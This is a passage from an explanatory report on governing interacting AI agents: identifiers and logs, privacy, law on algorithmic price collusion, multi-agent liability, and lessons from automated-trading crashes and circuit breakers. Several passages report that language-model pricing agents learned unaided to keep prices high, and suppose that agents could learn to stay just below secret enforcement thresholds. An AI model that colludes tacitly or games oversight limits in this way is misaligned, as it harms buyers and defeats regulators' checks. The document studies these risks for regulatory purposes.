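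A failure may not have started with the last agent in a chain. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. An authority that traced a failure back only as far as the agent that carried out the plan would often have blamed the wrong one. Tracing the fault to the planner would still not settle who should be held liable.

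On the open internet, the main obstacle is that nobody can make agents carry identifiers. Technical standards for identifiers exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identifiers themselves. Reid and colleagues compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after a body called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates. Issuers must also be able to cancel an identifier. Current decentralised systems often make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

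Reid and colleagues leave open whether governments should step in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, makes more practical proposals, which grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. It calls for standard identifiers and model registries, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. The monitoring would include automated containment that can act as fast as the agents do. That makes sense when an attack is spreading from agent to agent, because waiting for a human could allow serious damage. Overcharging does harm more slowly, so an authority has time to check for innocent explanations before acting.

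### Tracing agents without watching everyone

Records that let an authority trace agents could also let it watch people. An agent may book medical appointments, read political news and pay bills, so a log linking each action to a named person would reveal much about that person's life. Messages between agents add to the privacy risk, because language models are poor at leaving out private information. Reid and colleagues cite Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found leakage rates of roughly 40 per cent when models summarised meetings, despite explicit instructions to protect privacy.

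Several designs would reduce how much information is shared. With selective disclosure, an agent uses cryptography to prove one fact without revealing others, for example that its user has enough money but not how much. An agent could also prove that a registered person is responsible for it, while the issuer of the credential kept the person's name and released it only under a court order. Software can also replace names and birth dates with placeholders before an agent sees them, and store the real values separately. Someone still has to hold the names, and people who distrust that body have reason to object.

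How much an authority needs to know depends on the rule it enforces. To enforce a cap on database queries, it needs the number of queries each user made but not their content. It can audit pricing data using a firm's prices and sales, without knowing anything about individual customers. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of message, it would have to read the messages, which is much more intrusive.

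Firms' main concern is commercial secrecy. Pooled monitoring could make collusion easier if it gave sellers access to their rivals' data. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were lower when one seller couldn't see the other's. A monitoring body should therefore not pass the data it collects back to sellers. Reid and colleagues also want the thresholds that trigger automatic limits on shared resources to be secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but a firm can't deliberately comply with a limit it doesn't know, and would struggle to challenge a penalty.

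### What has been tried

Most of these tools have been put to some use, but usually in easier conditions than a regulator of collusion would face.

| Tool | Where people have tried it | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of pricing data | A related test on real procurement auctions | A requirement that pricing programs pass Hartline and colleagues' audit |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Simulated markets | Reliable use as evidence against real sellers |
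| Agent identifiers | Card payments by agents | A widely trusted issuer for the open internet |
| Registries | Voluntary directories where agents list themselves | A register that covers all agents and their owners |
| Activity logs | Inside individual firms | Signed logs that investigators can join across firms |
| Pooled monitoring | Fraud detection by banks | Monitoring for collusion across the open internet |

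Chassang and colleagues' 2022 auction test requires every firm's bidding history, whereas Hartline and colleagues' method requires only the records of the seller under audit. For card payments, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and each bank involved see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. This helps to trace purchases, but it doesn't cover an agent that sets prices or sends free queries.

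In the fraud trial run by the payments network Swift in 2025, 13 banks shared patterns of suspicious activity without sharing customer data. This is encouraging for privacy, but the banks all wanted to catch the fraudsters. Sellers that profit from a high price have no such reason to help an investigator, and Reid and colleagues accept that their agents would need monitoring under compulsory rules.

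There are few large systems to test these tools on. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry practice in mid-2026 and found that firms rarely connected agents on purpose, and that agents dealing with outsiders usually had narrow tasks. They still argue for building the shared infrastructure early, because adding it later may be expensive or impossible. This argument is stronger for identifiers and compatible logs than for automatic penalties, because an authority can't recover records that nobody kept, but it can introduce penalties once it knows how often its tests are wrong.

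## Whether the law reaches harm that no one agreed to

Suppose an authority has complete records from two petrol stations. The owners never spoke to each other and their pricing agents exchanged no messages, but each agent keeps its price high because the other does. Even with these records, the authority couldn't fine anyone in most countries, because competition law punishes agreements and there was no agreement.

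Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Daniel Glad, the US Justice Department official in charge of criminal antitrust cases, argued in a May 2026 speech (*Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Criminal Enforcement Daniel Glad Delivers Remarks*) that software changes the tools of collusion but not the rule against it. Anita Srinivasan, who wrote about AI liability as a master's student in law, argues that lawmakers have assumed a single agent, leaving a gap where agents from different companies interact. Glad was talking about price-fixing and Srinivasan mostly about accidents, and the law treats these very differently.

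### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, dates from 1890 and prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts take Section 1 to require a "meeting of minds". Competitors who agree on a price break the law "per se", meaning nobody has to prove that the agreement harmed buyers. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

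Sellers who independently arrive at the same price do nothing illegal. The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a petrol seller who expects his rival to match any price cut is sensible to keep his price up. To stop him, a court would have to order him to ignore his rival's likely response, or set the price itself. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that the seller could still choose to cut his price, and that a penalty would give him a reason to do so.

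Pricing software weakens Turner's argument. Nobody can make a manager forget a rival's posted price, but a court can order a firm to remove that price from its program's inputs. However, the program then can't respond to the rival's price cuts either.

Plaintiffs can prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), an appeal about hotel prices, the Third Circuit explained that similar conduct isn't enough. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. Motive and irrational conduct do little to distinguish an agreement from tacit collusion. Both petrol sellers want a high price, and each gives up the immediate profit from undercutting, whether or not they have ever spoken. That leaves signs of a conspiracy, which agents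 that learn to coordinate by themselves may never produce.

### Software that carries out a human cartel

Existing law clearly covers agreements that people make and software carries out. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. An overview on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists this among several cases in which authorities held firms responsible for what their automated systems did.

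Companies can sometimes be liable for collusion after very little human contact. Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking platform, capped the discounts that travel agents could offer through it at 3 per cent. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that travel agents who knew about the cap could be liable, even without an explicit agreement.

Glad expects software to make such cartels easier to detect. Every automated bid and query to a language model leaves a record, and engineers, data scientists and salespeople may all know how the tool works. Any of them can now earn a reward for reporting a cartel. In January 2026 the department paid its first whistleblower $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online used-car auctions. But such witnesses help only when there is an agreement to report.

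### Rivals that share a pricing tool

Suppose competing landlords never talk to each other, but all send private data to the same software company, which tells each what rent to charge. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel: the software company is the hub, its contracts with the landlords are the spokes, and an agreement among the landlords would be the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, which courts judge by the rule of reason.

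The best-known case concerns RealPage, the largest US supplier of such software for rented flats. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the suit in January 2025, alleging that the landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive data through RealPage and used its software to align their rents. A proposed settlement followed in November 2025. Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a federal judge had approved it. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV.

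According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the terms distinguish "runtime", when the software recommends a rent for a particular flat, from "training", when RealPage uses past data to build the models that generate those recommendations.

- **Runtime:** with narrow exceptions, RealPage may use only the landlord's own private data and public information.
- **Training:** private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force.
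- **Geography:** existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models may not distinguish between places within the country at all.
- **Price limits:** the software used to have a firm minimum rent and a flexible maximum. If it can now go 5 per cent above the maximum, it must also be able to go 5 per cent below the minimum.
- **Acceptance:** RealPage may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so.

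A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years but can end after four.

The federal settlement with RealPage removes the shared private data at the centre of the case, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* goes too far in saying that it gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". But the settlement includes no fine, so it took back none of the past gains. Private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. If a firm's gain equals its customers' loss, triple damages deter it only if it expects to pay them for at least one violation in three.

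By July 2026 the Justice Department had also proposed or obtained settlements with the landlords Greystar, Cortland, LivCor and Willow Bridge. Courthouse News reports that Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that a judge approved a similar $7 million deal with LivCor in June. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the states' own case against RealPage and three landlords continues.

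### What counts as a rim

Two US appeals courts have reached opposite conclusions about the same hotel software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, and in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived one against Atlantic City casino hotels. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the difference to the plaintiffs' allegations about data. The Atlantic City guests plausibly alleged that the software combined rivals' private data to recommend each hotel's prices.

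The guests also alleged that the hotels accepted the recommended price 90 per cent of the time, and that the supplier discouraged them from overriding it. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more for them, so their room revenue rose about 19 per cent. General inflation accounts for a good part of this. It is more suspicious that the hotels left rooms empty at high prices, because casino hotels used to keep rooms cheap to bring in gamblers, and empty rooms should have cost them money elsewhere. The ruling only lets the case proceed. The court assumed the allegations were true, as it must at this stage, and the guests still have to prove them.

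A shared language model could become a hub in the same way. Glad imagines two competitors that give the same model their private data and follow its recommended prices. He thinks they could be guilty of price-fixing if each understood that its data would shape the other's prices. He points out that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. The argument is much weaker if two petrol stations use the same model but give it only public prices, because neither owner has given the other anything, even though their agents might respond alike.

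Glad says that criminal charges are possible where competitors knowingly pool data to set each other's prices. Breaking the Sherman Act carries up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of up to $100 million for companies. But according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, no court has ruled on how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil case. In September 2026 Glad cautioned that the Atlantic City ruling came early in a private lawsuit, whereas prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

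California and New York have passed laws of their own. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It prohibits using or supplying a "common pricing algorithm" (one that several firms use and that draws on competitors' data) as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price such a tool recommends, and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes. It targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them, as well as landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow the recommendations. California's law doesn't ban shared pricing tools as such, although JBizNews' *Landlord Accused of Using Software to Keep Rents High* describes RealPage's software as banned in both states.

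### Agents that coordinate unaided

If the petrol stations' agents learn by themselves to keep prices high, as language models did in the experiments, there is no human cartel and no shared tool. Glad says intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", which works well against an owner who uses an agent to carry out a deal. But an owner who has read the experiments might buy a pricing agent in the hope that it will learn not to undercut the station across the road. Glad's argument doesn't help against him, because he intends the high price but hasn't agreed on it with anybody.

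The law could reach him if the facts changed slightly. If he told his competitor which agent he had bought and why, and the competitor then bought the same one, a court could infer an agreement. The case would be harder if the agents negotiated a price in messages to each other. An owner who knew about the messages would be in serious legal trouble. If he didn't know, the court would have to decide whether two programs can reach an agreement on behalf of firms whose managers never considered one.

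Mondaq reports the CMA's view that UK law doesn't prohibit tacit coordination, because the ban on anti-competitive agreements requires a common understanding between businesses. The CMA separately warns that advanced AI may learn to coordinate by itself. But in a market investigation, the CMA can impose remedies without finding that anyone did wrong, including ordering a company to sell part of its business. For the petrol stations, that might mean forcing an owner of several local stations to sell one to a newcomer.

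A market investigation could therefore end a high price that no cartel law forbids. But it is a weak deterrent, because sellers keep what they earned before the order, and the CMA is unlikely to start a long inquiry over two stations on a country road. The US Justice Department has no equivalent power. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court stopped it from using this power against parallel pricing when there was no other sign of improper conduct.

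| Law or judgment | Human cartel that uses software | Shared pricing tool | Agents that coordinate unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes | If there is a rim | No |
| RealPage judgment | Not its subject | RealPage's products only | No |
| California's AB 325 | If the cartel uses a shared tool | If there is a conspiracy or coercion | No |
| New York's rental law | If landlords use a shared tool | Rented homes only | No |
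| UK ban on anti-competitive agreements | Yes | If rivals share an understanding | No |
| UK market investigation | Possible | Possible | Yes, but without fines for past conduct |

Glad is right that old law works well for much of what enforcers have found so far. The right-hand column is nearly empty because liability depends on whether firms agreed, not on how much buyers lose.

### One loss and three companies

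Liability law starts from the harm, so it might seem better suited to damage that nobody planned. Suppose a warehouse stores cheese for small producers and uses a planning agent from company X to run the building cheaply. X's agent independently picks an energy agent from company Y and a delivery agent from company Z. One summer night, Y's agent turns off the cooling for two hours because electricity is expensive, and Z's agent moves a delivery into the same two hours because the roads are quiet. Either change would have been safe alone, but the doors open while the cooling is off, the building warms up, and a cheesemaker loses stock worth $90,000.

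Her simplest claim is against the warehouse, which had a duty to take reasonable care of her goods. If the warehouse is bankrupt or its contract limits what it must pay, she has to claim against X, Y and Z, none of which she has dealt with. Srinivasan discusses three legal routes for a case like this, and all run into difficulty.

Product liability requires a defective product. Y's and Z's agents each worked as designed, and the law usually doesn't hold the maker of a sound component liable when someone else builds it into something dangerous. The assembler, X, is the natural defendant, but X left its agent to choose the components while running. A court might reasonably answer that X designed an agent to combine other agents' work and should have made it check whether their plans conflict. Srinivasan points out that the rules for component parts assume a fixed assembly, so it is uncertain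 whether a court would take this view.

Under agency law, an employer is liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work. The warehouse authorised X's agent, but may not have known that Y's and Z's existed. Human agents sometimes appoint subagents with their principal's consent, and a court could treat the warehouse as having consented by letting X's agent delegate. But this would only give the cheesemaker a claim against the warehouse, which is bankrupt.

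If several companies are at fault, a court can hold them jointly liable. Suppose it puts X's share of the blame at 50 per cent, Y's at 30 and Z's at 20, and Z can't pay. If each company owes only its own share, the cheesemaker gets $72,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90,000 from X or Y, which must then try to recover Z's share.

To get that far, she has to show what each agent contributed, and Srinivasan notes that most systems don't record enough of what passes between agents. Even with perfect records, the court would have to divide the blame into percentages by judging who should have taken more care, because each agent's choice was necessary for the loss. The cheese would have survived if X's agent had chosen other specialists, if Y's had left the cooling on, or if Z's had kept the original delivery time.

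California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems are involved, the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence. Its wording seems to cover all three, since each developed an agent that played a part. The larger gap is that each company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the agents' combined effect, or that one of the others was to blame.

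AB 316 wouldn't help drivers who overpaid for petrol either. The sellers don't need to blame their agents, because they can say that they never agreed on a price.

### Rules written for AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the European Commission's draft guidance on applying the article assumes that one system causes each incident and that the harm comes from a single event. If two suppliers' control systems reacted to each other until a city lost power, each supplier could conclude that its own system had worked properly and report nothing. Harm that builds up from many small events could also go unreported.

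They want the guidance to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents as well. The Act leaves room for this by defining a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm, including death and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Broader guidance could therefore cover the power cut without a change in the law. It couldn't cover another of their examples, the rise in German petrol prices, because petrol pricing isn't among the Act's high-risk uses and a high price isn't among its listed harms.

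As of January 2026, the reporting duty in Article 73 was due to start that August. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the first of those dates. Article 73 is binding law, and the Commission's guidance only explains how to follow it.

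Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for AI agents. It advises companies to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them, but compliance is voluntary.

The UK's four main digital regulators, which cover competition, finance, communications and data protection, have also relied on statements. According to a second article on Mondaq, their foresight paper of March 2026 warned that agents based on language models can settle on high prices without being told to, but the regulators said the paper didn't indicate current or future policy. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, describes two later documents. A joint statement in October pointed out that existing law applies to AI agents. An open letter on 16 November told companies launching personal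 agents to talk to regulators "early and openly", and complained that some had not.

Neither document creates a new duty, though the laws behind them are binding, and the CMA can use its new enforcement powers to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But those laws mostly protect an agent's own customers, for example from misleading claims, and a petrol station that displays its high price honestly doesn't mislead anyone.

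### Closing the gap

One of Srinivasan's proposals is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent, X in the warehouse case, is responsible unless it can show otherwise. Suppose conflicts between specialists cause a $90,000 loss in one job out of 10,000, an average of $9 a job, and that a check costing $2 a job would prevent half of them. X will buy the check and save a net $2.50 a job if it expects to pay for the losses, but it has little reason to if it expects to blame Y and Z.

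The presumption would put the cost on X, the company best placed to prevent the conflict, and X could write contracts to recover money from Y and Z. But the presumption might lead X to work only with large, well-insured companies and shut out newcomers. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several insurers want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks, so insurance could be hard to get.

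Presuming collusion whenever agents' prices rise together would be much harder to defend. If collusion is rare, most of the sellers the presumption applied to could be innocent, and all of them would have to prove that they had priced independently.

Lawmakers could instead require firms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable coordination. A petrol chain might have to test its pricing agent against a copy of itself before using it, and then monitor its prices. The authority would no longer need to prove an agreement, only that the chain had skipped the test or ignored the result. US prosecutors already ask whether a company's compliance programme covers the antitrust risks of its pricing tools, but only in criminal investigations. It is difficult to decide what the chain must do if its agent fails the test. In one experiment, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices well below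 the competitive level, and firms would not accept a legal duty to price that low.

Srinivasan's other main proposal is compulsory traceability, under which every handoff between agents would leave a record of the instructions, the result and the developer responsible. This would help the cheesemaker a great deal, but it would help the drivers less, because complete records from the petrol stations would confirm that nobody had agreed to anything.

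The usual objection to such proposals is that they would discourage lawful and useful pricing. The Third Circuit acknowledges that pricing software can help businesses respond quickly to changes in demand and lower their costs. It also cites Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make sellers more tempted to undercut each other when customers are willing to pay high prices. A broad restriction on forecasting could therefore protect the collusion it was meant to prevent. A seller who matches a competitor's price cut also gives buyers a lower price today, even if promises to match can keep prices high.

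This objection is strong against any rule that penalises sellers for reacting to each other. It is much weaker against limits on pooled private data, because RealPage can still sell software that sets rents from public information and each landlord's own records. Unclear rules can also discourage useful software. The second Mondaq article reports that many large companies now forbid their suppliers to use AI agents at all, even for scheduling or invoicing inside the suppliers' own systems.

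## What the regulation of automated trading has achieved

States have regulated interacting machines longest in finance, where trading programs have been reacting to one another since the 1980s. Financial regulators don't need to prove an agreement between traders before they act on prices. If a share's price falls too far too fast, trading in it stops, regardless of who caused the fall.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

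On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained what happened in a joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (SEC and CFTC, 2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when the crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 pm, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

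At 2:32 a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, though the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so after accumulating about 3,300 they started to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell about 3 per cent.

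There were too few other buyers, so the high-frequency traders sold to one another. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program sold faster when volume rose, even if traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. Under its 9 per cent rule, the program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to those 27,000. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, and offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

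At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

By then the fall had spread to individual shares, because arbitrage firms had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that paused trading automatically after large price moves. Their staff didn't know whether the prices were real or a data error, and a significant number of the firms withdrew. Gregg Berman of the SEC described the result in a speech that October (*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, 2010). Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent at one point, but buyers across the whole market were offering less than about $25 million for them. A minute later the shares were down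 36 per cent. Some other companies' shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

By 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. They did not cancel trades closer to those levels, such as a sale at 55 per cent below.

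Most of these programs served their owners as intended. The high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the pauses protected the firms that withdrew. Each firm had good reason to pull back, but prices collapsed because so many did at once. The exception was the fund's program, which sold about 35,000 contracts into a fall it was helping to cause. A simple price limit would have served the fund better, so the crash was partly a failure of direct alignment.

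### Disputes over the cause

The CME objected that the fund's sales made up less than 9 per cent of volume while its program ran, and that more than half of them took place as the price was rising. The joint report's figures support the second point. Berman argued that the order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved a few minutes later, so its sales didn't have to coincide with each fall in price.

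The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (first version 2010), concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. They found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. On this account, the traders' normal behaviour became harmful in unusual market conditions, and an inspector who examined their programs on a calm day would have seen the same behaviour as during the crash.

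In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader the joint report had not mentioned, of contributing to the crash. Working from his parents' house in London, he had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later reconstructed the full order book and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, but found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. The official account has therefore held up fairly well, although experts were still arguing about the cause years later, despite having complete records from the exchange where the crash began.

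### Four kinds of rule

Regulators have since added or revised four main safeguards.

| Rule | What it requires | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls (US Rule 15c3-5, in force since 2011) | Brokers must block orders that exceed a client's credit limit or look like mistakes | One firm's faulty or excessive orders |
| Price bands on single stocks (US, from 2013) | No trades too far from a share's recent average price | A brief shortage of buyers or sellers |
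| Market-wide circuit breaker (US, from 1988, revised in 2013) | All share trading stops if the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Panic across the whole market |
| Testing and notification (EU, from 2018) | Firms must test trading algorithms, tell regulators that they use them, and be able to cancel all their orders at once | Programs that nobody has checked or can identify |

Pre-trade controls work only if firms set them properly. In August 2012, a year after the US rule took effect, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, partly because the firm had no adequate check on orders leaving its system. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255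 billion, but the rest reached an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The controls prevented most of the damage, but a limit on the whole order would have prevented all of it.

These controls apply to one firm at a time. They might not have stopped the mutual fund's program in 2010, since the fund intended the order and could afford it. The European rules go further by requiring firms to test that their algorithms won't contribute to disorderly trading, including under stress. Each order also carries a code identifying the algorithm behind it. But a test on recorded prices can't show how other programs would react. Trivedi and colleagues see the same weakness in testing AI systems on fixed data. Regulators don't approve each algorithm before use, and it is hard to know how many crashes the tests have prevented.

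### How price bands work

A month after the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause. From 2013, the exchanges replaced this system with price bands, which prevent such trades.

The band for a large company's shares is normally 5 per cent above and below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. When the lowest asking price falls to $38 and buyers are offering less, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the limit. If they don't, every venue stops trading the share for five minutes, and trading then restarts with an auction. The band follows the average, so a price can still fall a long way if it falls slowly.

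The evidence on the bands is mixed. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found fewer pauses in the largest shares than under the earlier system, but more in smaller ones. After a pause, prices tended to return to the range they had left, which suggests that temporary shortages of buyers or sellers had triggered the pauses, as intended. But cancelled trades, which the paper used to measure obvious errors, were no less common than before. Berman had warned in 2010 that price bands would treat "only the symptom" of erratic price moves.

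Private rules achieved much of this. The five-second pause that ended the fall in the E-Mini came from the CME's own rules, and the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator wrote the plan for price bands. The SEC approved it as a common plan that binds every venue. A common plan matters because in 2010 firms paused at different times, each to protect itself, and left too few buyers for everyone else.

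### The morning of 24 August 2015

The new safeguards faced their hardest early test when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts on 24 August. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Those 327 averaged more than three halts each, while about 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had none.

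A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On the morning of August 24, 2015, they often couldn't tell what the holdings were worth. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), by 9:35, five minutes after the official open, the New York Stock Exchange had begun trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 stocks. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the halts in funds to a surge in trading and the withdrawal of firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell.

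The rules for reopening then made recovery harder. NYSE Arca, where many of these funds are listed, limited how far a price could move in the auction after a halt. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $40 but panic had driven its price to $30. If the limit allowed it to reopen no higher than $33, many buyers' orders would go unfilled, and the next jump towards $40 could trigger another halt. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* describes how the limits slowed the rebound. The exchanges have since changed their reopening procedures.

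The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger on 24 August. Its threshold was a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500, and SPY, the largest fund tracking that index, fell by 7.8 per cent. But the index used Friday's closing prices for companies that hadn't yet opened on their main exchange, so the circuit breaker relied on a figure that understated the fall. If half an index has fallen by 8 per cent and the other half is still counted at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of only 4 per cent. The official figure never fell by more than 5.2 per cent. A halt might not have helped, as SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40.

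The circuit breaker had also failed to trigger in 2010, when its first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell as much as 9.16 per cent below its previous close, according to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010). The S&P 500 fell 8.58 per cent, enough to trigger today's rule.

### Rushing to sell before a halt

A halt can also create the panic it is meant to stop. Suppose the market will close once prices have fallen 5 per cent, and they are already down 4.5 per cent. An investor who planned to sell this afternoon may find the market shut, so she sells now. Others reason the same way, and their sales push prices down to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 how it could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. The rule creates a new collective action problem for investors, because each early sale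 gives others more reason to sell early.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like a clear case. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. The Trade reported that the breaker was triggered on its first day, 4 January, after weak manufacturing data. When trading resumed after the first halt, the fall reached 7 per cent in about six minutes. On 7 January this took about two minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

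The speed of the second falls fits the theory well, but investors also had real reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Either way, the design made things worse, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling for the rest of the day. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second brings only another 15-minute halt.

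The US breaker triggered four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the index never reached the second threshold, though it closed 12 per cent down on the 16th. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the group included the exchanges, which were judging their own system, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. March 2020 is also a poor test of the magnet effect, because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening and left little time for a rush to sell beforehand.

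In Taiwan, where a share's price could move at most 7 per cent a day, Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit, where a theory of panic selling would predict it. Hautsch and Horvath found in 2019 that pauses in the trading of single shares on the US exchange Nasdaq helped traders work out what a share was worth, but that prices were more volatile afterwards and trading was more expensive. Pauses seem better at correcting mistaken prices than at calming traders.

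### The race for speed

Automated traders also have a collective action problem on quiet days. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces it to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

The E-Mini trades in Chicago and SPY trades near New York, but both track the same 500 companies. When the E-Mini's price jumps, offers to sell SPY at the old price are briefly too cheap. The firms that made those offers try to cancel them while other firms try to buy first. Whoever's message arrives first wins, even if only by a millionth of a second. Firms that post offers lose some of these races, so they charge everyone slightly more to cover the losses.

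Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in such profits and split it equally if they are equally fast. A faster connection costs $2 million a year, and if only one firm has it, that firm wins every race.

| | Rival keeps its old connection | Rival buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its old connection** | $5 million | $0 |
| **Firm buys the faster one** | $8 million | $3 million |

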